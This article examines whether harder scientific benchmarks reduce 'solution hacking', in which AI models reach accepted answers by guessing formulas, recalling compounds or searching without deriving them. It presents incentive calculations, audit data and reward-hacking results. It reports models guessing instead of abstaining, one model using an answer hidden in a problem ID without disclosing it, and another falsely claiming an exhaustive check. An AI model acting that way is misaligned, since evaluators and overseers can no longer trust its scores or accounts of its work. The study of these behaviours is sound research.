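# Do harder scientific benchmarks reduce shortcuts by AI models? Benchmark designs that separate derivation from guessing

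## What a shortcut is and what makes a benchmark hard

A scientific benchmark is a set of problems with known answers that researchers use to measure and compare AI models. Some benchmarks draw on textbooks or student olympiads. Others collect questions from specialists at the forefront of their fields, as Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) does with its 2,500 questions. Most use answer-only grading, in which a program or a second model compares the final answer with a reference answer and gives credit if they match. The work the model shows before its final answer does not affect the score. People then take a high score as a sign of scientific reasoning, which assumes that the model reasoned its way to the right answers. When models approach full marks on one benchmark, researchers write a harder one, but it is an open question whether the added difficulty makes that assumption safer.

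Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, show a weakness of answer-only grading with a quadratic equation solved three ways. With numbers chosen for illustration, suppose a problem asks for the larger root of 2x² − 7x + 3 = 0. One solver applies the quadratic formula, gets (7 + 5)/4 and answers 3. Another applies the same formula but divides by 2 instead of 4 and answers 6. A third tries 1, then 2, then 3, sees that 3 makes the left side zero, and stops. Answer-only grading gives full marks to the first and third solvers and none to the second. But the third solver never showed that 3 was the larger root. On an equation with roots 3 and 8, the same procedure would also stop at 3, when the correct answer is 8.

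The solver who used the formula correctly produced a derivation, which is reasoning that establishes the answer, whether or not it follows the reference solution. The solver who tried numbers took a shortcut, which is a way of reaching the accepted answer without the reasoning or work the problem tests. Ren and colleagues call shortcuts in written scientific solutions "solution hacking".

Something similar happens on real research-level questions. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had three models write numbered solutions to 79 physics questions from HLE, leaving out multiple-choice items and those that needed only recall. Of the 237 solutions, 154 ended in the right answer, and 24 of those, about one in six, contained a genuine error. This count is somewhat uncertain because the lead author had to settle the label in 16 of the 24 cases. The 24 solutions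 are also not all shortcuts. Yeadon and colleagues attribute such right answers to a memorized item, a lucky guess or an error whose effect cancels, and a cancelling error can occur in an honest attempt. A shortcut may also contain no false step, as with the solver who tried 1, 2 and 3 and made no arithmetic errors.

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) calls answer-only grading incongruous with mathematics, which has valued proof over assertion since Euclid. But this grading takes little effort, and it is now used to train models as well as test them. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model attempts many problems, an automatic verifier checks each output, and training reinforces whatever earned a reward. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a form in which the reward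 is 1 if the extracted answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on such training, explains that the method is appealing because, for many tasks, the right steps are hard to demonstrate but a program can check the result. A model earns the same reward whether it derives a formula or reaches the answer by a lucky trial. Ren and colleagues conjecture that this kind of reward teaches models to guess and check rather than give up, though they did not run a training experiment to test this.

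### Three tests for a shortcut

Many good solutions involve guessing or differ from the reference solution, so a definition of a shortcut has to allow both. Ren and colleagues associate each problem with the ability it targets and the strategies that experts in the field would accept as legitimate ways to exercise that ability. A right answer is a hack if, at an essential step, the solution replaces the ability with something other than those strategies, and so never independently establishes the answer.

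They turn this into three questions. Does the shortcut replace the step that the problem tests, or only an incidental value? Does it bypass the targeted ability, or exercise it in a different way? Does the reasoning establish the answer, or only show that a candidate fits some of the conditions? In one physics case, the shortcut fails on all three counts. The problem is to find the shape of a hanging elastic rope whose natural length is zero, and it tests whether the solver can derive that shape from the law of elasticity. A model got stuck on the tension, recalled that the curve is a parabola ("I've seen this"), added two lines of justification afterwards, and received full credit.

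Trying out candidates can be a shortcut or part of a legitimate derivation. Two chemistry solutions use this technique to identify an unknown metal salt, but only one takes a shortcut. In the other, the model first reduces the given masses to a single linear equation, which leaves a one-parameter family of possibilities. It then tries iron, with an atomic mass of 56, checks it against every stated condition, and uses the same equation to exclude the other candidates.

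In the hacked solution, the model begins by recalling thallium sulfate and then confirms that thallium makes up 81% of its mass, as the problem requires. It never computes the figure for thallium carbonate (87%) or thallium nitrate (77%). Working forwards from the data would not have been hard. If 81% of the mass is thallium, each mole of thallium comes with about 48 grams of something else, which fits one sulfate group (96 grams per mole) shared between two thallium atoms. The model should have used the 81% figure to identify the compound, but used it only to check a remembered answer. Ren and colleagues distinguish the two solutions by whether the data came before the candidate, whether anything excluded the competitors, and whether the model did the arithmetic on which the argument depends.

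Their main mathematical example is less convincing. The problem gives a 32-digit number and asks for six consecutive primes whose product equals it. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested the odd numbers between 200,130 and 200,200 for primality, and multiplied runs of primes until one matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack by all three tests. But a whole number factors into primes in only one way, so no other set of primes could have the same product, and the solution looks sound by the third test. That leaves the judgment that the problem called for some number-theoretic argument rather than a well-aimed search, and a reader might ask what that argument would be.

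So whether a method is a shortcut depends on what the item is meant to test. Researchers discuss this as construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) explains as whether a test measures the phenomenon it is intended to measure. School testing has dealt with the problem for longer. In *Deepening the Validity Argument for the Problem-Solving Measures 3-5*, Bostic, Matney and colleagues cite the 2014 American testing standards, which list five kinds of evidence that can support a test, including evidence about "response processes", or what test takers actually do. At one point in one of their problems, fourth-graders must work out how many $14 child tickets cost $672 in total. Some pupils divided, while others guessed multiples of 14 and narrowed their guesses to 48. The researchers counted guess-and-check as a legitimate strategy, since the test measures problem solving and multiplying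 48 by 14 confirms the answer. On a test of long division, the same work would not show the skill being tested.

The idea of a shortcut does not apply to recall questions, where the task is retrieval. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, give an example from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark. The question asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. The answer is "appeal to ignorance", which a person who has never met the term cannot derive from the question. Ren and colleagues tried their automatic auditor on recall questions as a control, and before calibration it flagged 75.5% of the solutions, but that figure is meaningless as a measure of shortcuts. A test of higher-level thinking, by contrast, needs evidence that people are not just recalling something, according to notes from the National Assessment Governing Board,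 which oversees the main national school tests in the United States. HLE mixes both kinds of question, so Ren and colleagues advise auditing it subject by subject.

### Four things called difficulty

"Harder" is also imprecise. A problem can take more work to solve without a shortcut and still be the same kind of problem. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) adds disks to the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. Under the same rules, three disks need at least 7 moves and seven disks need at least 127.

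A problem can also be hard because it requires rare knowledge. In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) describe hard items as requiring expertise that nobody can infer from surface features, and often judgment that no set of rules captures. A specialist may solve such a problem in two lines, while everyone else may fail however long they work.

The form of the answer also affects how easily it can be guessed. A blind guess succeeds one time in five on a question with five options, one time in a thousand if the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and almost never if the answer is a long decimal or a complicated formula. An answer that is hard to guess can make a problem harder to fake without making it harder to solve. Ren and colleagues noticed that PHYBench, a physics benchmark, was among the hardest they audited and yet drew the fewest shortcuts. They suspect the form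 of its answers is the reason, though they call the pattern suggestive rather than causal. An answer that resists blind guessing may still be found by search. Nobody would guess six particular six-digit primes by luck, but the problem statement supplied a product to check them against, which was enough for a search to find them.

Finally, some problems are hard because they are defective. The reference answer is wrong, or the problem statement is ambiguous or impossible, so a correct solution gets no credit. Yeadon and colleagues found an HLE problem about metal fatigue that requires a maximum number of load cycles. The reference answer assumes ten million, although one million is an equally standard choice. A low score on such problems is not evidence of weak reasoning, and a model that matches a wrong reference answer probably did not derive it.

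All of this depends on the solver. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) estimated difficulty from the results of more than 4,000 language models on each of six datasets, using item response theory, a standard tool of educational testing. In its simplest form, the theory gives the probability that a solver of ability θ succeeds on an item of difficulty β as 1/(1 + e^−(θ−β)). When ability equals difficulty, the probability is one half, and one more unit of ability raises it to about 73%. The estimates correlated only weakly with most human measures of difficulty. The number of reasoning steps in the solution correlated with difficulty for models at 0.49 on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, but at −0.08 on MATH, a set of competition problems. Questions chosen because professors find them hard may therefore not be hard for a model.

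### Two rival claims

One view is that harder problems should reduce shortcuts, and much of the case for it concerns contamination. A benchmark is contaminated when test problems, their answers or close copies are in a model's training data or in what it can look up during the test. In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) compare this to two students who both score 92%, one by reasoning and the other by having seen the answer key. They count prior access as contamination only when it lets the model reach its score by means other than the claimed ability. Keeping a test set private stops the items themselves from leaking into training data, but the published case reports or papers behind them remain available, and a model with tools can still find an answer left in its working files.

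Esposito and Zhang argue that easy items are more likely to appear word for word in training data, while hard ones circulate less because specialists write them in controlled settings. If the answers to hard problems are also difficult to guess, models have to derive them rather than rely on recall or luck. The argument is reasonable, but they assert the link between difficulty and exposure without measuring it. Their formal model treats the two as separate quantities, and their labor-market data come from micro1, a company that supplies expert evaluators.

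Some measurements support their view. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, let an AI agent search the web while it answered medical questions. The agent retrieved pages with explicit answers for about a quarter of the questions from MedMCQA, an older exam collection, compared with 3 of 149 from HLE. Age may explain this gap better than difficulty, since Wang and colleagues attribute it to the older sets having been online longer and copied more widely. HLE was also affected, and the score inflation they report, up to 4%, was on its biology and chemistry questions.

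The opposing view is that difficulty can encourage shortcuts. Harder problems make honest success rarer or more laborious, so a shortcut that is as easy as before becomes more attractive, and a model that cannot derive an answer loses nothing by guessing one. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) deliberately creates this situation with hard versions of tasks that require two to ten times as much honest work but leave the available exploits unchanged. Roth and colleagues planted cheats in their puzzles and found that most models used them more as the puzzles got harder. The models in both studies were using tools, and using a planted solution file differs from guessing a formula in a physics derivation. But Ren and colleagues also found more shortcuts in written solutions on their harder benchmark sets.

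The two views conflict less than they seem to, because they rely on different kinds of difficulty. Shortcuts may become less common if the material is rarer and the answers are harder to guess, but more common if the problems take more work and guesses are still checked the same way. A new benchmark may well combine all of these conditions.

Shortcut use can be measured in different ways. The shortcut rate is the share of all solutions, right or wrong, that use a shortcut. The credited-shortcut share is the share of answers marked correct that a shortcut produced. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 easy problems correctly, two of them by shortcut, and uses no other shortcuts. On 100 hard problems, it answers 20 correctly, again two by shortcut, and tries shortcuts that fail on 40 others. Its shortcut rate rises from 2% to 42% and its credited-shortcut share from about 2% to 10%, although shortcuts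 produce two correct answers on each set.

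## When a shortcut pays under answer-only scoring

How many shortcuts earn credit depends mainly on two chances: the chance that the solver can derive the answer, and the chance that a shortcut finds it when the solver can't. Call the first p and the second g. Suppose the solver always attempts a derivation, notices when it has failed, and then tries a shortcut. It derives the answer on a share p of the problems. On the other 1 − p it tries a shortcut, which succeeds a fraction g of the time and so adds (1 − p)g to the score. The total under answer-only grading is p + (1 − p)g, and the credited-shortcut share is

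(1 − p)g / (p + (1 − p)g).

The share of all problems that the solver answers correctly without a shortcut, known as its derivation-adjusted accuracy, is just p.

Let g be 0.2, the chance that a blind guess is correct on a question with five options. On an easy benchmark with p = 0.9, the solver derives 90 answers in every 100 and gets 2 more by shortcut, so shortcuts make up 2.2% of its correct answers. On a hard benchmark with p = 0.3, it derives 30 and gets 14 by shortcut, so the share rises to 31.8%. The shortcut succeeds at the same rate on both benchmarks, but on the hard one the solver uses it more often and derives fewer answers.

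| p | Derived, per 100 problems | Credited shortcuts, per 100 problems | Credited-shortcut share | g that would keep the share at 2.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90 | 2 | 2.2% | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 60 | 8 | 11.8% | 0.033 |
| 0.3 | 30 | 14 | 31.8% | 0.0095 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 18 | 64.3% | 0.0025 |

The last column follows from the odds of honest success, p/(1 − p). The ratio of credited shortcuts to derived answers is g divided by these odds, so added difficulty lowers the credited-shortcut share only if it reduces g by a larger factor than it reduces the odds. If p falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the odds fall from 9 to 3/7, a factor of 21, so g would have to fall from 0.2 to about 0.0095 to keep the share unchanged.

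How hard that is depends on the answers. If the hard benchmark asks for a whole number from 0 to 999 and the solver can only guess blindly, g is 0.001 and the share drops to about 0.2%. When g comes from contamination, it may fall by less. The search agent that Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested was roughly twelve times less likely to find an explicit answer for an HLE question than for one from the older medical collection. A drop of that size in g would make up for a fall in honest success from 90% to about 42%, but not for a fall to 30%.

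The value of g also depends on the model. Ren and colleagues' results on competition and HLE problems imply that shortcuts hit the accepted answer about 7% of the time for GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, and about 46% of the time for the much stronger GPT-5.5. GPT-4.1 still had the higher credited-shortcut share, 44% against 21%, because it derived under 6% of the answers while GPT-5.5 derived 38%. These figures are rough because the automatic auditor behind them misses many shortcuts, but they suggest that models that are better at deriving answers also tend to be better at guessing them.

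### Adding the cost of effort

So far the solver has turned to a shortcut only after a derivation failed. If the shortcut is cheap, that is a wasteful order. Let a derivation cost d units of effort and a shortcut s units, and suppose the solver can recognize success, as it could with the six primes whose product it knew. It tries one method and, if that fails, the other. If the two chances are independent, it solves the same share of problems in either order. Only the expected effort differs: d + (1 − p)s if it derives first, and s + (1 − g)d if it tries the shortcut first. The second sum is smaller when

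g/s > p/d,

that is, when the shortcut offers more chance of success per unit of effort.

With g = 0.2 and p = 0.9, it makes sense to try the shortcut first only if it takes less than about 22% of the effort of a derivation. With p = 0.3, the limit rises to about 67%. Harder problems usually take more work too. If the derivation effort d has also grown fivefold, it makes sense to try a shortcut first even if it takes three times the effort of the original, easier derivation.

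Trying the shortcut first leaves the total score unchanged, so nobody could detect it from the score. But it raises the credited-shortcut share from 2.2% to 21.7% at p = 0.9, and from 31.8% to 45.5% at p = 0.3. Derivation-adjusted accuracy falls from 90% to 72% in the first case and from 30% to 24% in the second, although the solver's ability is unchanged. An audit of its solutions would understate what it can derive, because it took the shortcut on some problems that it could have solved by derivation.

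Often the solver can't tell whether a shortcut has worked, so it must choose one method. If effort is measured in points, the shortcut is the better choice when the effort saved, d − s, exceeds the accuracy lost, p − g. With g = 0.2, the saving must exceed 0.7 points at p = 0.9, but only 0.1 at p = 0.3.

*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) builds a detector on the same idea, that models exploit a loophole when doing so is easier than the task. The detector measures how early a model's reasoning contains enough to earn the reward. In one case, the problem's ID number contained the answer, and the model used it without mentioning it in its written reasoning. On mathematics problems, the detector performed more than 65% better than a large language model that read the reasoning for signs of cheating. This supports the link between shortcuts and low effort when a loophole reveals the answer.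 The detector would be less useful for a problem like the elastic rope, where the model recalled the parabola only after getting stuck on the physics.

### Charging for wrong answers

Under answer-only grading, a wrong answer and a blank both score zero. Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs L points, while abstention, an explicit statement by the model that it cannot solve the problem, still scores zero. A guess now gains 1 point with probability g and loses L points with probability 1 − g, so its expected score is g − (1 − g)L. This is above zero only if

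g > L/(1 + L).

With a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, guessing raises the expected score if the guess is more than 50% likely to be right. That threshold rises to 75% with a penalty of 3 points and 90% with a penalty of 9. With no penalty, guessing raises the expected score whenever the guess has any chance of being right.

School tests have long used a version of this called formula scoring. *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests* (Frary, 1988) gives the score as R − W/(C − 1), where R is the number of right answers, W the number of wrong ones and C the number of options per question. Someone with 25 right and 12 wrong on a five-option test scores 25 − 12/4 = 22. The penalty is L = 1/(C − 1), which makes the threshold 1/C, the success rate of a blind guess. Blind guessing therefore breaks even on average, but guessing from partial knowledge still raises the expected score. A test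 taker who can rule out one option on each of 15 four-option questions and guesses among the other three can expect 5 right and 10 wrong, a gain of 1⅔ points. Early instructions told people not to guess when unsure. In 1967 the psychometrician Frederick Davis objected that those who ignored this advice were likely to outscore equally able people who followed it.

Testing specialists disagree about how much such penalties help. *Optimal Correction for Guessing in Multiple-Choice Tests* simulates students' choices and finds that the best penalty is relatively high. Such a penalty puts cautious students at a disadvantage, but the measurement error this causes is smaller than the error the penalty prevents. Frary reports that studies of real tests generally found little benefit or harm. According to the Paris School of Economics' summary of *Efficient Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests*, formula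 scoring leads people to leave more questions blank. Neither formula scoring nor counting right answers sets the mark for a blank efficiently, and in simulations both needed about 30% more questions to match the accuracy of an efficient rule.

When an AI benchmark asks for a free-form number or expression, the number of options, C, is in effect enormous, so formula scoring imposes almost no penalty for a wrong answer, even though an educated guess may have a fair chance of being right. If every model answers every question, formula scores are only a rescaling of the number of right answers, so applying the penalty afterwards would not change the models' ranking.

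Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models keep stating falsehoods with confidence partly because most tests reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. They prove that when wrong answers carry no penalty, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test taker believes, because it scores zero and at least one possible answer must have some chance of being right. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, including HLE, graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose choosing a confidence threshold t, setting the penalty for a wrong answer at t/(1 − t), and stating both in the question, so that answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds t.

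Guessing can raise a model's accuracy score even when most of the guesses are wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, gave two OpenAI models 4,326 short factual questions. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and declined to answer the rest. An older model, o4-mini, answered nearly everything and scored higher on accuracy, with 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. When the instructions said that only correct answers counted, GPT-5-mini started guessing too, and its accuracy rose to 21.8% while its errors rose to 76.7%. Assuming its original answers stayed the same, about 9% of the extra guesses were right, and a penalty of roughly a tenth of a point per wrong answer would have cancelled the gain from them. The questions involve no derivation, so these guesses are not shortcuts in the sense used here, but the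 incentive to guess is the same.

A solver also needs an accurate estimate of its own g to follow the penalty rule. Kalai and colleagues told four leading models from 2025 about penalties equivalent to 3 and 9 points, and all four scored below zero, which is worse than they would have scored by declining every question.

A more basic limit is that penalties for wrong answers favor any reliable method, including a reliable shortcut. The search for six primes could check its own result, so g was close to 1 and no reasonable penalty would have discouraged it. GPT-5.5's shortcuts succeeded 46% of the time on average, so they would still gain points on average with any penalty below about 0.85 points. A penalty of 1 point, meanwhile, would discourage an honest derivation that the solver is only 40% sure of.

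### Where the incentive acts

A shortcut "pays" a language model only figuratively. A student who leaves blanks may lose a university place, but a model receives nothing for a high score, and taking a benchmark does not change the model. The pressure to take shortcuts must come earlier, from training and from the developers who decide which version of a model to keep.

In RLVR, the reward serves as the score, so the share of credited answers that came from shortcuts is also roughly the share of reinforced attempts that used one. At p = 0.1 and g = 0.2, that share is 64%. Very hard problems may therefore be poor training material under answer-only grading, since most of the attempts reinforced on them are guesses.

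Ren and colleagues conjecture that the same incentive operates in RLVR, where solution hacking would be a rational policy because guessing sometimes earns the reward and giving up never does. If so, they suggest, training should penalize the process as well as the outcome. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) had already induced shortcuts by training a model against a weak verifier, though they used logic puzzles rather than scientific problems.

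The conjecture explains why a model would guess rather than abstain better than it explains why a model would guess rather than derive. A reward of 1 or 0 doesn't depend on effort, so a preference for easier methods would need another cause, such as a limit on the length of an attempt, or honest success being too rare to reinforce. In the same paper, Ren and colleagues found that shortcut rates fell with each successive version of the GPT and Gemini models they compared, and in Anthropic's Claude Opus until version 4.8, when the rate rose again. This is only weak evidence against the conjecture, because outsiders don't know how training changed between versions.

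Developers can add to the pressure without training on a benchmark because, as Kalai and colleagues point out, scores guide the choice of data, architectures and algorithms throughout development. They tested a safeguard on Google's Gemini 3 Pro that asks the model each question twice and withholds the answer if the two responses disagree. It reduced errors but also lowered accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a company competing on accuracy has a reason to leave it out. With a 1-point penalty for errors, the safeguard raised the average score from 0.43 to 0.52. These results demonstrate the incentive, but not that any company has acted on it.

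### What the calculation leaves out

When a derivation fails, real solvers sometimes make an honest mistake instead of trying a shortcut. In the data from Ren and colleagues, GPT-4.1 took a shortcut in 64% of the cases where it did not reach the right answer cleanly, compared with 24% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If q is the chance that the solver tries a shortcut after failing, then qg replaces g in the formula. Difficulty could also change q, which the simple version of the formula doesn't account for.

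Deriving and guessing also overlap more than two separate chances imply. A half-finished derivation may raise g by leaving only a few candidate answers, much as partial knowledge rules out options on a multiple-choice test. The formula leaves out honest attempts whose errors cancel, which may account for some of the flawed solutions that Yeadon and colleagues found.

It also assumes a grader that makes no mistakes. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) studies verifiers that systematically accept wrong answers or reject right ones, errors that a model may learn to trigger or avoid. In controlled experiments, such errors delayed learning, left it stuck at a lower level or made training collapse. A deliberate tolerance also helps a guesser. Ren and colleagues accepted numerical answers within 5% of the reference. A solver that knows only the order of magnitude, and guesses evenly on a logarithmic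 scale, would hit that window about 4% of the time, more than four times the g of 0.0095 that would have kept the share at 2.2%.

Both p and g vary across the problems in a benchmark, and the share of correct answers that come from shortcuts depends on which problems are open to them. Suppose half the problems have p = 0.9 and half have p = 0.3, with g averaging 0.2. If shortcuts work 40% of the time on the hard half and never on the easy half, they produce 19% of the correct answers. If these rates are reversed, they produce 3%. The final score is weak evidence of this share. A score of 44% fits p = 0.3 with g = 0.2, p = 0.44 with no successful shortcuts, or p = 0.1 with g = 0.38. Someone has to read the solutions to tell these apart.

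## Audits of written solutions at three levels of difficulty

Ren and colleagues audited 4,131 written solutions in mathematics, physics and chemistry in a study published in August 2026. They sorted the problems into three tiers by source. The easy tier has textbook problems from SciBench, a college-level collection, and problems from the two lowest levels of MATH-500, a selection from MATH. The medium tier has contest problems from IMO-Bench, PHYBench and SciOlympiad, and the hard tier has HLE questions. Eleven models wrote 3,528 solutions for the medium and hard tiers, and a group of leading models wrote the other 603 for the easy tier. The researchers told all the models to solve the problem step by step and did not mention shortcuts.

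Model judges audited most of the solutions. To build them, Ren and colleagues started with a single automatic auditor. PhD experts labeled 300 solutions from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro without seeing the auditor's verdicts. The auditor had flagged 107 of these as shortcuts and passed 193. Ren and colleagues used 180 of the expert labels to revise the auditor's instructions and kept 120 for testing. Many of the new rules concern borderline cases. A solution counts as a shortcut if it skips the required step, even openly, or cites an equation from a paper instead of deriving it. But a solver may use standard theorems and approximations, and search through cases when that is the intended method.

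The same three models form the final panel and decide by majority vote. No model judges its own solutions, so when a panel member wrote the solution, the other two must both flag it for it to count as a shortcut.

### Shortcut rates by tier

| Share of solutions that use a shortcut | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.5% | 38.3% | 41.3% |
| Physics | 2.0% | 15.9% | 26.9% |
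| Chemistry | 3.9% | 32.5% | 39.4% |
| All subjects | 2.2% | 28.3% | 37.4% |
| All subjects, strongest version of each model family only | 2.2% | 16.1% | 26.3% |

The shortcut rate rises with each tier in every subject. The easy-tier figure amounts to 13 solutions. In all three subjects, the rate increases most between textbook and contest problems. In mathematics, it rises only three percentage points more from contest problems to HLE.

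The last row shows the effect of difficulty better, because the other rows include weak models that did not attempt the easy tier. Ren and colleagues describe the medium and hard rates as pooling all eleven models, but in mathematics the eleven models' own rates average about 35%, which is below the figure for either tier. The first six models they audited average 41%, which is consistent with the tier figures, and three of those six got fewer than 20% of the answers right. Counting only the strongest versions shrinks the rise from the easy tier to the hard one by about a third, from 35 points to 24.

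Part of the remaining rise occurs simply because models fail more often on harder problems, which gives them more chances to take shortcuts. A fairer comparison uses q, the chance that a model takes a shortcut when it does not reach the right answer cleanly. On the easy tier, 11% to 13% of solutions fall short in this way and 2.2% use a shortcut, so q is between 17% and 20%. On the two harder tiers, q is about 40% for the eleven models together, but it can be much lower for the strongest models. It is 28% for Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max and 24% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the best models, q seems only a little higher on hard problems than on easy ones, and most of the rise in their shortcut rate seems to come from failing more often. This estimate is rough because the easy tier had only 13 shortcuts.

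### How many shortcuts earned credit

Ren and colleagues' definition of a hack requires a right answer, but they told the judges to assess how the model solved the problem, not whether the answer was correct. Most of the shortcuts the judges flagged were failed attempts. Averaged over the eleven models, about 29 of every 100 solutions on the harder tiers used a shortcut, and about 7 of those 29 earned credit.

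That makes the average share of credit that comes from shortcuts roughly 19%. On the easy tier, this share can't be more than about 2.5%, even if all 13 shortcuts led to right answers. So it also rises with difficulty, though less sharply than a jump from 2.2% to 37.4% suggests.

| Model | Accuracy | Derivation-adjusted accuracy | Credited-shortcut share | Shortcut rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 38.0% | 21.0% | 22.0% |
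| Kimi K3 | 46.9% | 41.7% | 11.0% | 12.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 40.4% | 8.2% | 14.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 33.1% | 21.2% | 20.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 26.0% | 23.7% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.5% | 11.0% | 28.8% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 5.7% | 44.1% | 60.4% |

Removing the credited shortcuts changes the ranking. GPT-5.5 has the highest accuracy of the eleven models but ranks third on derivation-adjusted accuracy, behind Kimi K3 (from the Chinese company Moonshot AI) and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 4.7's solutions were about as likely to end in an accepted answer with a shortcut (43%) as without one (42%), so checking its final answers is almost no help in identifying which solutions used shortcuts.

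Small differences in this table should be read with caution because the voting rule favors the models on the panel. Flagging a solution by Kimi K3 takes two votes out of three, but flagging one by Gemini 3.1 Pro takes two out of two. This rule may partly explain why Gemini has the lowest credited-shortcut share, at 8.2%. The table leaves out DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which gave no response on 22.7% of the problems because its reasoning ran too long. It is unknown how many of those attempts would have ended in a shortcut.

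### Kinds of shortcut

The judges also sorted 682 shortcuts by kind. In mathematics, 44% were guessed formulas and 25% guessed answers. Another quarter were searches, in which the model tried numbers, enumerated candidates, or worked out small cases and extended the pattern. In physics, 66% were guessed formulas. In chemistry, 60% were guessed answers, typically a recalled compound like thallium sulfate. Searches made up less than 7% of shortcuts in each science. Ren and colleagues explain that a search needs a target that is easy to check, which physics derivations and chemical identifications rarely provide.

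These percentages are approximate because it is harder to judge what kind of shortcut a solution takes than whether it takes one. The first auditor and the experts agreed on the kind in fewer than half of the 67 solutions that both flagged.

Two of the mathematical cases show that a guessed formula can look plausible. One problem is to find the longest round trip through 1,038 equally spaced points on a circle. According to the model's solution, the maximum for an even number of points, n = 2m, "is known to be" 2m² − 2m + 2. The model checked this formula for 4, 6 and 8 points and then substituted 1,038, without arguing that a longer trip is impossible.

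The other problem asks for a formula for a sequence that begins 1, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9. The terms look like multiples of a fixed number, rounded down, and the model used this pattern. From the tenth term, 16, it estimated the number at about 1.6 and chose the golden ratio, 1.618. The golden ratio is a good guess because it often appears in such problems, but any multiplier from 1.6 to 1.66 gives these seven terms.

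### Newer versions of the same models

Models from different companies differ in more than ability, so Ren and colleagues also compared successive versions within three families on 289 problems from the harder tiers. The shortcut rate fell from 49.5% to 37.0% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, and from 20.7% to 13.4% between Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro. In the Claude Opus family, it fell from 50.3% for version 4.5 to 20.4% for version 4.7, then rose to 35.2% for version 4.8, which was also less accurate than its predecessor.

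The chance of a shortcut after a failure also fell, so fewer failures do not fully explain the decline. The same outside judge assessed every version in a family, so results can be compared within a family but not between families, because some judges are much stricter than others. On a shared sample of 300 solutions, Gemini and Claude each flagged about 26%, while GPT-5.2 flagged 46%.

### How reliable the judges are

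The panel agreed with the experts on 75.4% of the solutions, while a judge that passed every solution would have agreed on 65%. The panel found 63 of the 103 shortcuts that experts confirmed, or 61%. It also wrongly flagged 32 of the 190 solutions that the experts considered clean, so about a third of its flags were false alarms.

The judge could have caught some of the missed cases only by redoing the work. In one, a model claimed to have checked exhaustively that a number was prime. The first auditor accepted the claim, but the expert did the arithmetic and found that the number is 23² × 1867. The false alarms included honest mistakes that looked like fabrication and complete case analyses that looked like brute force. In two instances the problem was impossible, which made the model's attempts to solve it look suspicious.

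Agreement also varied by subject. The first auditor agreed with the experts on 81% of the mathematics solutions but only 64% of the chemistry ones. The chemistry figure is barely better than chance, given how often each side flagged a solution. The panel agreed with the experts more often than the first auditor did in every subject, though its agreement was still lowest in chemistry.

The best possible figure is hard to estimate because only one expert labeled each solution, so nobody measured how often experts agree. In a small pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether an HLE physics solution contained an error. If experts agree about as often on shortcuts, a judge could not do much better than that.

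Ren and colleagues describe all their rates as lower bounds because the panel misses 39% of real shortcuts and wrongly flags only 17% of clean solutions. These two figures don't establish that. Clean solutions usually outnumber shortcuts, so the panel can wrongly flag more solutions than it misses. Suppose 200 of 1,000 solutions really use a shortcut. A panel with these error rates would find 122 of them and wrongly flag 136 clean solutions, giving a count of 258 instead of 200. It would undercount only if more than about 30% of the solutions used shortcuts.

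Ren and colleagues have a better argument, which allows for the way they drew the sample. The sample contains extra flagged solutions, so the panel's error rates in it may not hold elsewhere. But the experts confirmed 63% of the first auditor's flags and found shortcuts in 21% of the solutions it had passed, and these two figures do carry over to the three sampled models' other solutions. Ren and colleagues applied such figures, broken down by subject and model, to the auditor's results for those models. The estimated shortcut rate rose from 31% to about 37% in mathematics, from 13% to 22% in physics and from 21% to 38% in chemistry. The automatic rates are therefore probably too low for these three models on the harder tiers.

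The experts did not label any easy-tier solutions, however, so the low shortcut rate for that tier depends entirely on the model judges. If the experts had found shortcuts in 21% of the passed solutions there too, the true easy-tier rate would be about 22%, and most of the difference between the tiers would disappear. This is unlikely, because judges miss shortcuts mainly on problems they can't solve themselves, and these models can solve textbook problems.

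False alarms could also account for part of the trend. Ren and colleagues see the 2.2% on easy problems as a sign that the panel does not flag indiscriminately. But if the panel tends to mistake honest errors for shortcuts, it would have had few chances to do so on the easy problems, where 89% of the answers were right, and many more on HLE.

### Other differences between the tiers

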